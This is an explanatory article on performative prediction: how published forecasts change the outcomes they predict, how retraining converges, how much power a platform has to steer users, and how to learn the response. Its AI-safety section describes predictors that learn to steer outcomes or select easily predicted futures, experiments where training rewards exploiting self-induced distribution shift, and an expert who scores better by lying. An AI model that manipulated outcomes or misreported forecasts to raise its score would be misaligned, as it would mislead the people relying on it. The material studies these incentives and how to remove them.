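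He defines accuracy by a set of tests. A test c(x, p) gives each case a weight between −1 and 1, and the predictor passes if its weighted average error is small:

|E[c(x, p)(y − p)]| ≤ τ for every test c in the set.

If the only test gives every case equal weight, the average forecast must match the average outcome. Simon required only this, as did Grunberg and Modigliani. A test that gives weight only to clients over fifty requires the averages to match within that group. Perdomo calls a predictor that passes all the tests performatively multicalibrated.

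The trainer finds such a predictor by publishing forecasts one at a time and observing each outcome before making the next. Perdomo uses an existing algorithm called K29. At each round it adds up the past errors, giving more weight to cases and forecasts that resemble the current ones:

S(p) = sum over past rounds i of k((x, p), (xᵢ, pᵢ)) × (yᵢ − pᵢ).

The function k measures the resemblance and must change gradually with p. A positive S(p) means that past forecasts similar to p were, on balance, too low. The algorithm then chooses the next forecast as follows.

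1. If S(1) is zero or positive, publish 1.
2. Otherwise, if S(0) is zero or negative, publish 0.
3. Otherwise, S changes sign between 0 and 1, so search for a value of p at which S(p) = 0 and publish it.

The rule works because a new error never reinforces the accumulated error S. After a forecast of 1, the outcome cannot exceed 1, so the new error is zero or negative while S is zero or positive. The reverse holds after a forecast of 0, and in the third case S is zero. The total error after T rounds therefore grows no faster than the square root of T, so the average error shrinks towards zero.

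Suppose the job centre publishes one forecast a month and applies two tests, one for the overall error and one for the error weighted by the forecast. The corresponding function is k = 1 + p × pᵢ. The centre publishes 1, 0, 0, 1 and 0, and then 0.5, which comes true, and it keeps that forecast from then on. It publishes the same series if its response has a slope of −1.5, the slope at which retraining failed. The numbers in this example are unusually convenient, and the search has a drawback, because for five months the centre trains either everybody or nobody on the basis of forecasts it has no reason to believe.

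Perdomo turns the series into a single predictor by choosing one of the past prediction rules at random for each new person. The randomness is necessary because there may be no single correct forecast when the response jumps. At the centre that trains everyone above 0.5 and nobody else, the algorithm's forecasts stay close to 0.5. About half are at or just below 0.5, and 80 per cent of those clients stay unemployed. The rest are just above 0.5, and 20 per cent of those clients stay unemployed. The average forecast and the average outcome are both about 0.5, but each forecast is off by about 30 points. K29's guarantee doesn't rule out these errors because it covers only tests that change gradually with p, and such tests give almost the same result at 0.499 and 0.501. When the response jumps, forecasts can therefore meet the calibration guarantee and still be far off.

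The error τ falls in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of rounds, so halving it takes four times as much data. With 100 tests and 95 per cent confidence, Perdomo's limit is 0.21 after 10,000 rounds and 0.021 after a million. The limit applies to an average over everyone, so if a test picks out a tenth of the clients, an error of 0.021 in that average could be an error of 0.21 within that tenth.

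Perdomo's limit shrinks even if every client responds to the predictions, but the response term in Rodemann and colleagues' bound does not shrink. The two results are compatible because Perdomo evaluates the predictor only on people who receive its predictions.

He also assumes that predictions change only outcomes, and that a person's outcome depends only on that person's features and forecast. The second assumption holds for a pupil who gets help because of her own score, but not for a driver whose journey time depends on what a traffic app told everyone else, unless the app makes one forecast for the whole road.

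For binary outcomes, Perdomo proves that a predictor that passes suitable tests is also approximately stable, meaning that no model in the comparison class has a noticeably lower squared error on the data the predictor produces. Retraining within that class would therefore barely improve the predictor, even where repeated retraining would never have found it.

### Learning before release when the response is known

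Perdomo's trainer learns from people who have received forecasts. In *PAC Learnability in the Presence of Performativity*, Kirev, Baltadzhiev and Konstantinov (2025) consider a trainer who has only records from before the model's release but knows how people will respond. They ask whether a class of models is learnable, meaning that a trainer with enough data can, with high probability, get as close as desired to the best model in the class.

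In Kirev and colleagues' traffic example, a model labels each road "busy" or "clear". Let P be the chance that the road would be busy without the app. A "busy" label sends drivers elsewhere and lowers the chance to aP. A "clear" label attracts drivers and raises it to (1 − b)P + b. A trainer who knows a and b can use the old records to estimate how often any model's labels would be wrong after release. Kirev and colleagues choose the model with the lowest estimate. They prove that any class of models learnable without influence is still learnable when the response has this linear form.

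With a = b = 0.5, a "busy" label halves the chance of congestion, and a "clear" label halves the chance that the road stays clear. The table shows how often each label is wrong.

| Chance of congestion without the app | "Busy" wrong, before → after release | "Clear" wrong, before → after release |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% → 55% | 90% → 95% |
| 50% | 50% → 75% | 50% → 75% |
| 10% | 90% → 95% | 10% → 55% |

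For a road with even odds of congestion, either label is wrong 75 per cent of the time after release. In every row, the error after release is half the error before release plus 50 percentage points. A model that was always right before release would therefore be wrong half the time afterwards.

In one respect, learning has become easier. Kirev and colleagues' bound, like Rodemann and colleagues', contains a complexity term. Its coefficient falls from 2 without influence to 1 here, because the response halves every difference in error between models, so picking the wrong model adds only half as much error. The same model is still the best, but it has become much less accurate. "Learnable" therefore means only that the trainer can get close to the best model available, which may be poor.

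The result also depends on the trainer knowing the response. If the trainer knows a and b only to within ±0.05, the general bound on the excess error rises by up to 30 percentage points. More records from before the release cannot remove all of this uncertainty. Kirev and colleagues extend their result to responses that also change people's features. The trainer must then know the factor by which each kind of case becomes more or less common, and that factor cannot exceed a fixed limit.

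Their experiments compared retraining with their direct method, which uses knowledge of how borrowers respond to predictions. They took real credit records, simulated borrowers' responses, and relabelled the records after each round as if the latest model had been in use. Retraining reached the same model as the direct method in one setting but alternated between two models in another. In the second setting, a prediction of default multiplied an applicant's chance of defaulting by 0.8, while a prediction of repayment changed it from P to 0.52 + 0.48P, which is always above one half. An applicant whose original chance was below 0.625 therefore had a less than even chance of defaulting after a prediction of default and a more than even chance after a prediction of repayment. A model that could fit each applicant exactly would reverse its prediction for these applicants in every round.

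### Correct forecasts with the highest error

A forecast can match the frequency of an outcome and still be a poor guide to whether it will happen in a particular case. In the self-fulfilling version of the job centre, q(p) = 0.2 + 0.6p, the fixed point is again 0.5. Retraining from 0.8 gives 0.68, 0.608 and 0.565, so the forecasts move steadily towards it. The performative risk of publishing p is

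PR(p) = 0.2 + 0.2p − 0.2p².

The risk rises from 0.232 at the first forecast to 0.244 and 0.248 at the next two, and approaches its maximum of 0.25 as the forecasts approach the stable one. The risk is lowest, at 0.2, for forecasts of 0 and 1, although each misses the frequency by 20 percentage points.

Perdomo and colleagues proved that the distance between a stable model and the model with the lowest performative risk is at most 2cε/γ, so the two are close when the influence is weak. Here c is a limit on how steeply the loss can change with the outcome. For this job centre, the maximum distance is 0.6 and the actual distance is 0.5. On a scale from 0 to 1, a maximum that large gives the centre little assurance that its stable forecast is a good one.

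Perdomo constructs a more extreme case to show the limits of his theorem. There are no features, and the event happens with frequency p + 0.01 if the published probability p is 0.5 or less, and p − 0.01 if p is higher. Every forecast is off by 0.01, so no single forecast is a fixed point. But a predictor that publishes 0.5 half the time and a very slightly higher number the other half has errors of +0.01 and −0.01, which cancel out, so it passes every test that changes gradually with the forecast.

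Its squared error is about 0.25, the same as the variance of the outcome, so it explains none of the variation. The highest risk of any fixed forecast is 0.2501, at 0.49 and 0.51. A forecaster who always publishes 0 also explains none of the variation, but has a squared error of only 0.01 because publishing 0 makes the event happen only once in a hundred cases.

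## The view that influence lets a predictor make itself accurate

If publishing a forecast of 0 keeps an event rare, the forecaster can have a very small error without knowing anything about what causes the event. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner conclude that a predictor with influence can be accurate either by fitting the world better or by changing the world to fit its predictions.

### Learning and steering

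Suppose that a firm uses model φ and considers replacing it with model θ. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner split the performative risk of the new model into two parts:

PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))].

Risk(θ, D(φ)) is the new model's average loss on the data that the old model produced. The firm reduces this loss by learning. The part in brackets is the change in loss caused by the new model's effect on the data, and the firm reduces it by steering. Without influence, D(θ) and D(φ) are the same, so the bracketed part is zero.

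Take a video platform that publishes one number p, its forecast of the chance that a visitor will watch a certain video. It puts the video at the top of the page for a share p of its visitors. Of those who see it there, 90 per cent watch it, and of the others, 10 per cent do. The frequency of watching is then

q(p) = 0.9p + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.1 + 0.8p.

The forecast 0.5 comes true and is calibrated, but its squared error is 0.25, no better than forecasting a fair coin toss. If the platform publishes 0 instead, nobody sees the video at the top, only 10 per cent watch it, and the squared error is 0.10. The table breaks down the performative risk of several new forecasts for a platform that currently publishes 0.5.

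| New forecast | Error on current data | Change from steering | Performative risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | −0.40 | 0.10 |
| 0.25 | 0.31 | −0.10 | 0.21 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.50 | −0.40 | 0.10 |

A trainer who looks only at the current data has no reason to move from 0.5, because every other forecast fits those data worse. Retraining from any starting point also leads to 0.5. A trainer who accounts for the forecast's influence would publish 0 or 1. These two forecasts are equally accurate, although everybody sees the video under one and nobody sees it under the other.

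A predictor with influence does not always gain by steering. For the job centre, where q(p) = 0.8 − 0.6p, the performative risk is 0.8 − 2.2p + 2.2p², which is lowest at p = 0.5, where the forecast matches the resulting unemployment rate. If the centre publishes 1, only 20 per cent of clients stay unemployed, and if it publishes 0, 80 per cent do. Extreme forecasts push outcomes in the opposite direction, so the centre cannot use them to make its clients predictable.

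### Why extreme outcomes lower the error

Tsoy, Kirev and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impact of Performative Risk Minimization for Binary Random Variables*, work out when steering pays for an outcome that either happens or does not. They write the expected squared error of a forecast p as

(p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The expression (p − q)² measures how far the forecast misses the frequency, and q(1 − q) measures the randomness of the outcome, which remains even if the forecaster knows q exactly. The randomness is 0.25 when q is one half and zero when the event always or never happens. A forecaster without influence can reduce only the miss, but one with influence can also reduce the randomness, sometimes by accepting a larger miss. By publishing 0 instead of 0.5, the video platform raises the miss from 0 to 0.01 and cuts the randomness from 0.25 to 0.09.

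The slope of the response determines how far this goes. Substituting q = a + bp gives an error of

(1 − 2b)p² + (b − 2a)p + a.

If b is below one half, the curve is bowl-shaped, with its lowest point at p = (2a − b)/(2 − 4b), or at the nearest end of the range if that value lies outside it. If b is one half or more, the curve is straight or bends downward, so a forecast of 0 or 1 has the lowest error. The video platform's slope of 0.8 is well above one half.

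Below the threshold, the distortion is milder. With q(p) = 0.35 + 0.4p, a forecast of 0.583 would come true, but a forecast of 0.75 has the lowest squared error, 0.2375 compared with 0.243. The event then occurs with a frequency of 0.65, so the forecast is 10 percentage points too high. A forecaster rewarded only for accuracy would therefore mislead its audience by 10 points to reduce its error very slightly.

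Tsoy and colleagues find a different pattern for self-negating predictions. In this case, the forecast with the lowest performative risk is biased towards one half, because the response to an unbiased forecast would make the outcome more random. They compare it with a naive forecast that repeats the last observed frequency, starting from a world at rest. The naive forecast is more biased and moves outcomes further when predictions are self-negating. When they are self-fulfilling, it is unbiased and does not change outcomes, so the distortion comes from minimising performative risk.

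A forecaster's incentive to influence outcomes also depends on when people react to its forecasts. A routing company can update its congestion forecasts so quickly that drivers react to each one only after the company has checked it. The forecaster then has no reason to influence drivers unless it is also judged on the next round. Suppose that an event happens 60 per cent of the time, and that its next frequency will be the average of 60 per cent and the current forecast. If the second round counts for 90 per cent as much as the first, the best opening forecast is about 66 per cent. This forecast is about 6 points too high for the first round, but it raises the next frequency to about 63 per cent, which makes the second round easier to predict.

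### Measuring the power to steer

How much a firm can gain by steering depends on how many people it reaches and how strongly they respond. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a measure of this, called performative power:

P = the largest value, over all actions f open to the firm, of the average over people u of E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))].

Here z(u) is a person's data under the firm's current conduct, and z_f(u) is what that data would be if the firm took action f. The function dist measures the difference between them, and E averages over chance. The response rate counts people whom the current predictions have changed, whereas performative power measures the largest average change the firm could cause by acting differently. If the video platform currently publishes 0.5 and the top position never puts anyone off, switching to 0 or 1 would change the decision of 40 visitors in 100 about whether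 to watch the video, so the platform's performative power is 0.4.

A firm's performative power limits how much it can gain from steering. Under suitable conditions, the performative risk of a model fitted to current data exceeds the lowest possible performative risk by at most ξ × P, where ξ depends on how steeply the loss can change with the data. For the video platform, the excess is 0.25 − 0.10 = 0.15. A firm with no performative power gains nothing from steering and can only learn. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare such a firm to one that must take the market price as given. They report that, in a simple economic model, a monopoly has the most performative power, personalised predictions increase it, and competition between two firms with interchangeable services reduces it to zero.

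*An engine not a camera* (Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt, 2024) measured performative power in online search. An antitrust case had given such measurements practical importance. In 2017 the European Commission fined Google's parent company, Alphabet, 2.42 billion euros for favouring its own comparison shopping service in search results. The EU's Court of Justice upheld the decision in 2024.

The researchers had no access to the search engines' algorithms, so they wrote a browser extension that rearranged the results page on the user's own computer. For each search, the extension randomly left the page alone, swapped two of the top three results, hid advertisements and shopping boxes, or combined a swap with hiding. It then recorded the position of the result the user clicked. More than 80 people used it for five months and made about 57,000 searches, almost all of them on Google. Because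 the extension chose arrangements at random, a difference in clicks between them measures the effect of position, not relevance.

Moving Google's top result down one place cut its click rate from 43 to 24 per cent, a reduction of 44 per cent, although the figure in the paper's introduction is 42 per cent. Moving it down two places reduced its clicks by more than half. When advertisements and shopping boxes also appeared above the results, the combined reduction was 66 per cent. The effect was larger on Bing, but very few of the searches took place there. These figures are lower bounds on performative power, since Google could rearrange its pages more drastically than the extension did. The participants may not represent search users in general, however, because the researchers recruited them personally.

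Hardt and Mendler-Dünner use these results to estimate Google's power over a rival shopping site. Suppose that 80 per cent of the site's search traffic comes from Google, that 70 per cent of those visits happen while the site is among the top two results, and that demoting the site would remove about 53 per cent of those top-two visits. Google could then redirect 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.53, or about 30 per cent, of the site's search traffic.

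The experiment also shows how a predictor's influence can be mistaken for learning, although it measured clicks rather than the accuracy of predictions. In every arrangement that Mendler-Dünner and colleagues tried, the result in first place received the most clicks on average. If Google had used any of these rankings and then checked it against clicks, the ranking would have seemed accurate. Google's own ranking did contain information about relevance, because its usual top result got more clicks in first place than other results did when the extension put them there. Google's ordinary click records combine the effects of position and relevance, and the researchers could separate them only by changing the order at random.

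### Whether a predictor would learn to steer

A firm can decide to steer what it predicts, but writers on AI safety worry that a predictor could come to do so without anyone intending it. *Predictors as Agents*, a post on an online forum, describes a hypothetical, very capable system that predicts what a camera in an AI laboratory will record. The staff read its predictions and act on them, so to be accurate, the system must output a prediction that comes true after they have read it.

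There may be several such predictions. In the post's example, two colleagues, Alice and Bob, distrust each other, and Bob consults the system. If it predicts that Alice will denounce him, he spreads rumours about her and she denounces him. If it predicts that she will support him, he makes peace and she supports him. According to the post, the system would output the prediction whose outcome was easier to predict, and so would select the future on which it scores best. In an extreme case, that could be a future in which people behave very simply because something terrible has happened to them.

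The post's author later withdrew the argument in a note at the top. Suppose the system gives one self-consistent future, A, a probability of 70 per cent and another, B, 30 per cent. If it samples its predictions in these proportions and people fulfil them, A happens 70 per cent of the time and B 30 per cent. Training moves the system's probabilities towards the observed frequencies, which they already match, so the system does not come to predict B more often even if B is easier to predict well. The author still expects simpler futures to end up with more weight, because they are easier for the learning method to represent.

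The correction depends on the training method. If a trainer instead runs many predictors, each in its own copy of the laboratory, and keeps the ones with the highest total score, a predictor that always chooses the easier future will win. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested how this kind of selection affects learning systems. Auto-induced distributional shift is their term for a change that an algorithm causes in its own input data. They call an incentive "hidden" if a system could score better by causing such a shift but its training method would not lead it to do so.

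In their simplest test, a system predicts two random numbers that each average zero, so the best forecast for both is zero. However, if its forecast for the second number exceeds 0.5, the first number will be exactly zero in the next round. A forecast just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the expected squared error on the second number and lets the system predict the first number perfectly in the next round. This lowers the total error over time if the first number's variance is above 0.25, but it is not the intended solution.

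Systems trained by ordinary gradient descent, which adjusts a forecast after each error, passed the test. They almost never used the loophole, because each adjustment reduced the error in the current round without regard to the next. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the systems often failed, because a learner that happened to forecast above 0.5 had lower errors later, so the selection step copied it.

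The second test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays each round against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers the agent's reward by 0.5 now and raises it by 1 in the next round. The researchers set the agents to value only the current reward, so an agent that behaves as intended should never cooperate. Population-based training again led many of them to cooperate. Q-learning, a common method that estimates the value of each action, also led to cooperation, even without selection among learners. In three of five runs, the Q-learning agent kept cooperating 80 to 90 per cent of the time. It usually repeated its last move, so it associated cooperation with the rewards from earlier cooperation.

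Krueger and colleagues also built a simulated news recommender. Showing users an article increased their interest in its topic, and users who liked what they saw came back more often. With population-based training, the recommender became accurate sooner, and its users' interests changed faster and further. In a typical run, one type of user made up almost the whole audience after a few hundred steps. The extra shift appeared only in recommenders that were more than 60 per cent accurate. At low accuracy, population-based training caused less shift than ordinary training. This fits the worry that a recommender needs skill to steer its users, but the researchers had built the shift into the simulation. They showed that changing the training method can strengthen it, but did not measure its size on any real platform.

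They proposed a remedy called context swapping, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment after every step, so that a learner that makes the next round easier helps a competitor instead of itself. In the two simple tests, this reduced the unwanted behaviour almost to the level of ordinary training, though with some settings agents still cooperated up to 20 per cent of the time. It did not work well in the news simulation. For newer generative models, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner cite 2024 work by Pan and colleagues, in which feedback from the world encouraged the models to exploit their objective and cause harm that accuracy tests did not detect.

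### Training that gives no reward for steering

A trainer can remove the incentive by ignoring the effect of a forecast on the outcome. To show how, Treutlein and Hudson start from scoring rules, which assign a forecaster a score for each pair of forecast and outcome. A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster without influence gets the highest expected score by reporting the true probability, and strictly proper if every other report scores less. For an event with frequency q, the expected score under a proper rule has the form

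S(p, q) = G(p) + g(p)(q − p),

where G is a curve that bends upwards and g is its slope. If q depends on p, the score changes with the forecast at the rate

g′(p)(q(p) − p) + g(p)q′(p).

The first product moves the forecast towards the frequency. The second is the reward for steering, which comes from the forecast's effect on the frequency. For squared error, counted as a negative score, g(p) = 2p − 1 and g′(p) = 2. If the video platform publishes 0.4, the frequency is 0.42. The first product is then 2 × 0.02 = 0.04 and the second is −0.2 × 0.8 = −0.16, for a total of −0.12. A trainer who follows the total therefore lowers the forecast towards 0. Dropping the second product would raise it towards 0.5 instead.

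Programmers call the instruction that drops the second product a stop-gradient, because it makes the software treat the frequency as a constant. Training on historical records has a similar effect. No forecast can change past events, so a predictor gains nothing on such data by learning to influence outcomes.

A predictor trained in this way may still understand that people will react to its next forecast. Treutlein and Hudson model this situation as a game between two parts of the system. One part chooses the forecast that best matches the system's current belief, and the other updates that belief to account for the forecast's effect. The game reaches equilibrium only at a fixed point, so the resulting forecast can be self-fulfilling even though nothing rewarded the system for steering. In the story of Alice and Bob, the system could settle on predicting either the denunciation or the reconciliation,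 depending on where it started and how it searched.

Treutlein and Hudson consider this safer than an oracle that maximises its score, because people who read the forecasts learn what the oracle believes will happen, and because the oracle does not choose among the fixed points to serve its own objective. Developers could also try to ensure that the only fixed point is a safe one. Treutlein and Hudson still think the safest oracles would predict only things they cannot influence.

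Small gradient steps also converge to some fixed points that full retraining does not reach. Treutlein and Hudson prove that small enough steps converge to a fixed point from nearby forecasts if the slope of the response there is below 1, however steeply negative it is. When the job centre's response had a slope of −1.5, each round of retraining moved the forecast further from 0.5. If the centre instead moves its forecast one fifth of the way towards the observed frequency at each step, the forecast's distance from 0.5 halves every time.

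The incentive to steer returns whenever training compares forecasts by the scores they eventually receive. Treutlein and Hudson give several examples. Policy-gradient methods, common in reinforcement learning, estimate how the expected score changes with the forecast, including the change due to influence. A system that tries forecasts at random and records the average score of each will find that 0 and 1 score best on the video platform. A search over training settings can have the same effect if it keeps the settings with the lowest accumulated loss, as in Krueger and colleagues' experiments. A developer could therefore use a stop-gradient in the main training and still reward steering when selecting among the finished models.

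### Changing what the predictor is scored on

Another option is to change the score rather than the training method. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) notes that most research on the usual scoring rules assumes that forecasts have no influence, an assumption McCarthy stated explicitly in 1956. Oesterheld and colleagues show that an expert who maximises a proper score generally does not report a fixed point when the forecast has influence. They also prove that, for a binary event and an expert with bounded influence, some scoring rules bring the best report as close to a fixed point as desired.

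The formula for the rate of change shows how such a rule can work. If the expert's best report lies between 0 and 1, the two products cancel out at that report. The forecast then misses the frequency by q′(p) × g(p)/g′(p), so steering causes only a small miss when g is small relative to its slope. One such rule uses g(p) = e^(Kp), which makes g(p)/g′(p) equal to 1/K. For the video platform, the best report under this rule is 0.5 + 4/K. With K = 100, the platform publishes 0.54 and 53.2 per cent of visitors watch the video, so the forecast misses by less than one percentage point. Under squared error, the best report was 0 or 1.

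With K = 100, the rule makes the reward for a small correction e⁵⁰ times as large near a forecast of 0.54 as near 0.04, so an expert would have almost no incentive to correct a low forecast. Oesterheld and colleagues also prove that no scoring rule can give such a guarantee for more than two outcomes, so a routing company that predicts which of three roads will jam could not use this solution.

Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, adds audits to a similar model. Strictly proper scoring rules alone still don't stop experts from manipulating the world, but Chan constructs a simple class of scoring rules that removes their incentive to do so.

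Another approach is to ask for conditional forecasts. The job centre could publish the risk of staying unemployed with training (20 per cent) and without it (80 per cent). If the forecasts affect clients only by determining who gets training, both numbers stay correct whatever the centre publishes.

Even so, an expert may have a reason to lie. Suppose that 40 per cent of clients stay unemployed after course A and 90 per cent after course B, and that the centre will choose the course with the lower forecast. If the expert reports both figures honestly, the centre chooses A and the expert's expected squared error is 0.24. If the expert gives the true figure for B but claims 95 per cent for A, the centre chooses B and the expected error is 0.09. Nobody then takes course A, so the false forecast is never tested. A score for conditional forecasts must therefore also deal with forecasts for the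 options not chosen.

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher in AI safety, proposed using a random device to occasionally hide an oracle's answer, and scoring the oracle only when its answer is hidden. Because a hidden answer cannot influence anyone through its content, the oracle gets its best expected score by predicting what happens when no forecast is published. That prediction is 0.8 for the job centre and 0.1 for the video platform.

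This removes the incentive to steer but restricts what the oracle can tell its users. The forecast of 0.8 is far too high once the job centre acts on it. The unread oracle therefore suits questions about a world without the forecast, such as the baseline risk that an alarm should report. It is also slow to train. If the device hides one answer in a hundred, the oracle needs 100,000 questions to get a thousand scores. Treutlein and Hudson discuss a different design by Armstrong, the backwards-facing oracle, which scores each forecast against past outcomes. This design does take the forecast's influence into account, and they prove that it can converge only to fixed points.

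### Whether the learning bounds restrain a powerful predictor

Rodemann and colleagues' bounds grow looser as more people respond, but this doesn't limit steering, because a loose bound allows a large error without requiring one. If the video platform switches its forecast from 0.5 to 0, it changes the behaviour of 40 visitors in 100, and its squared error falls from 0.25 to 0.10. The best possible forecast after this change is 0.1, with an error of 0.09, so the platform's performative excess risk is only 0.01.

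This measure holds the changed population fixed, so it excludes any gain from steering. The forecast of 0.5 has zero performative excess risk, which makes it slightly better by this measure than the forecast of 0, although its actual error is two and a half times as large. A predictor's influence can therefore weaken its learning guarantee while lowering its error.

Rodemann and colleagues assume so little about how people react that their bounds also have to allow for the most damaging response. A predictor that knows the response does not face this uncertainty. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner point out that anyone with a model of the response can calculate the performative risk of every candidate before deploying it. The video platform needs only the numbers 0.1 and 0.8 to work out that 0 and 1 are the most accurate forecasts. Kirev and colleagues' proof that a known response preserves learnability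 supports the same conclusion.

The knowledge has to be correct, however. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner report a result by Lin and Zrnic for trainers who estimate the response with a simplified model. Part of the resulting excess performative risk comes from limited data and shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. The rest comes from using the wrong kind of model and stays the same however much data the trainer collects.

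If a predictor misestimates the slope, steering can increase its error. Suppose the video platform's true response is q(p) = 0.3 + 0.4p, but the platform believes it is 0.1 + 0.8p. It publishes 0 and expects an error of 0.10. Instead, 30 per cent of visitors watch the video and the error is 0.30. Publishing 0.5 would have given an error of 0.25, the lowest possible under the true response. Both lines give a frequency of 0.5 when the platform publishes 0.5, so a platform that has only ever published that number cannot tell from its records whether steering would reduce or increase its error.

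## The view that influence is needed to learn how people respond

The response function q(p) = a + bp contains two unknown numbers, and a video platform that always publishes 0.5 gets only one equation for them, a + 0.5b = 0.5. Suppose that it also publishes 0.7 and that 66 per cent of its visitors watch the video. Only one line fits both observations:

b = (0.66 − 0.5)/(0.7 − 0.5) = 0.8 and a = 0.5 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.1.

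If the true line had been 0.3 + 0.4p, 58 per cent would have watched. The platform can therefore learn how people respond only by influencing them in at least two different ways. *Regret Minimization with Performative Feedback* (Jagadeesan, Zrnic and Mendler-Dünner, 2022) also starts from the premise that nobody knows the response in advance, so a trainer has to deploy a model to see the data it produces.

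Retraining produces some of this variation by accident. The job centre published 0.8 and observed 0.32, then published 0.32 and observed 0.608, which is enough to calculate the slope, −0.6. But once the centre has settled at 0.5, it publishes the same number in every round, so further records only make its estimate of the frequency at 0.5 more precise and add no information about the slope.

### How far to vary the forecast

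Suppose that the job centre splits its clients at random into two halves, applies a forecast of 0.5 + δ to one half and 0.5 − δ to the other, and trains the corresponding share of each. It estimates the slope by dividing the difference between the two frequencies by 2δ. With n clients and outcomes near even odds, chance alone gives the difference a standard error of about 1/√n, so

standard error of b ≈ 1/(2δ√n).

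With 10,000 clients, varying the forecast by 0.05 either way gives a standard error of about 0.10, so the slope probably lies between −0.8 and −0.4. Varying it by 0.2 reduces the standard error to about 0.025 and narrows the range to between −0.65 and −0.55. The centre would need 160,000 clients to reach that precision with the smaller variation.

The larger variation reduces accuracy more per client. The centre's performative risk is lowest at 0.5 and rises by 2.2δ² on either side, which is 0.0055 for the smaller variation and 0.088 for the larger. Multiplying each increase by the number of clients needed for a standard error of 0.025 gives 880 in both cases. Learning the slope to a given precision therefore adds the same total squared error whichever variation the centre chooses, but a smaller one spreads it over more people and more time. For the video platform, every move away from 0.5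 lowers the error, so experimenting does not reduce its accuracy.

The centre can also use the two halves to estimate what would happen without any forecast. Extending the line to p = 0 gives 0.8, with a standard error of about 0.013 for the larger variation and 0.05 for the smaller. The centre can therefore learn how untrained clients behave from records in which the forecasts influenced everyone's chance of training. Rodemann and colleagues' bounds cannot reflect this, because they are derived without assumptions about the shape of the response, and Corollary 3.11 uses later rounds only to count how many people change.

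The recovery depends on the response being a straight line. At a centre that trains everyone above 0.5 and nobody else, the smaller variation would give a slope of −6 and the larger a slope of −1.5, and neither slope describes the jump at 0.5. A third forecast would reveal the problem. The random split also matters, because if the centre published 0.3 one year and 0.7 the next, a recession in between could change the frequency as much as the forecast did.

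### When existing records are enough

An operator may already have varied its predictions without planning to. In *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, Mendler-Dünner and colleagues study when records of features, predictions and outcomes are enough to determine the average outcome for people with features x if their prediction were set to ŷ. For a binary outcome, this average is Kim and Perdomo's function p*(x, ŷ).

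Such records are usually not enough, because most models always give the same prediction to people with the same features. Suppose that a bank scores applicants by their debt x, on a scale from 0 to 1, and predicts a default risk of 0.5x. Debt raises the true default rate directly, and the prediction raises it further through the interest rate:

default rate = 0.4x + 0.6ŷ = 0.4x + 0.6 × 0.5x = 0.7x.

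The records are equally consistent with a world in which the rate is 0.7x and predictions have no effect. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, no amount of data can distinguish the two explanations when predictions are of this kind. They give three conditions under which the effect of predictions can be recovered.

The first is randomness in the predictions. If the bank adds random noise to its scores, some applicants with the same debt get different predictions, and the bank can compare them. This works for any new model that gives each person a prediction the old model could have given them. Some operators already add noise to protect privacy. Randomness in the decision can also work, if the prediction affects people only through that decision.

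The second condition, over-parameterisation, holds when the model is more complex than the direct relation between features and outcome. Suppose the bank predicts 0.5x + 0.2x² instead. The default rate is then 0.7x + 0.12x². An analyst who knows that the direct effect of debt is a straight line can attribute the whole x² term to the prediction and divide 0.12 by 0.2 to get the prediction's true weight, 0.6. But if the direct effect were curved, the same records could arise without any influence from the prediction, and an analyst who assumed a straight line would find an influence that did not exist.

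Discrete predictions are the third case. A bank that labels applicants "safe" or "risky" gives different labels to similar applicants just above and just below its cut-off, so a jump in defaults there measures the label's effect. Such jumps can prevent any single forecast from coming true, but here they make influence easier to measure. To extend the result to applicants far from the cut-off, the analyst must assume that the label affects everyone equally. The over-parameterised case needs a similar assumption, but randomised predictions do not.

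Mendler-Dünner and colleagues tested all three conditions on census records of income, to which they added a simulated effect of predictions. When none of the conditions held, a model that used the old predictions as an input did worse under a new predictor than one that ignored them, because its estimate of the predictions' effect included effects of the features. When any one of the conditions held, the model that used the predictions did as well as a model trained on data from the new predictor, and even a little noise was enough. With 5,000 records, its errors grew as the new predictor moved further from the old one, so the researchers recommend changing a deployed model gradually. The tests show that the method works when its assumptions hold, but not whether they hold in practice, because the researchers built them into the simulation. The method also needs a record of every prediction,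 which few public datasets contain.

Kim and Perdomo prove another advantage of randomised predictions. Without learning the full response function, a trainer can use ordinary supervised learning on randomised data to build what they call a performative omnipredictor. From this one model, a user can calculate a decision rule for each of many different goals that does nearly as well as any rule in a chosen class. A school district could use the same model both to forecast graduation accurately and to get more pupils to graduate. The proof assumes that predictions don't change people's features, but it assumes nothing else about how predictions change outcomes. The amount of data needed grows with the number of possible predictions.

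### Deploying models in order to learn

When the records don't reveal the response, the trainer can deploy models for that purpose. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, do this in two stages. They assume that deploying a model shifts every case by an amount proportional to its parameters:

z = z₀ + μθ,

where z₀ is the case as it would have been without influence and μ is an unknown table of numbers. In the first stage, the trainer deploys n models with random parameters and estimates μ by regression. The trainer then deploys the model whose parameters are all zero, which has no influence, and collects n ordinary cases. The second stage needs no deployments. For any candidate θ, the trainer adds the estimated shift to each ordinary case and calculates the average loss, then picks the candidate with the lowest.

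Suppose the trainer wants to come within Δ of the lowest performative risk, the model has d parameters, and each case has about d values. The two-stage method needs a number of samples proportional to d/Δ, while methods that try out models and use only their scores need about d²/Δ². Halving Δ therefore quadruples the data those methods need but only doubles it for the two-stage method. The two-stage method's guarantee requires a smooth and strongly convex loss as well as the proportional shift.

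Miller and colleagues compared the methods in a simulation of a bank whose applicants adjust their features to get better credit scores. The two-stage method needed only a few thousand samples, while a search based on scores alone had not finished after a million. The simulated applicants responded exactly as the two-stage method assumes, though real applicants might not, so the comparison shows how much a correct model of the response helps.

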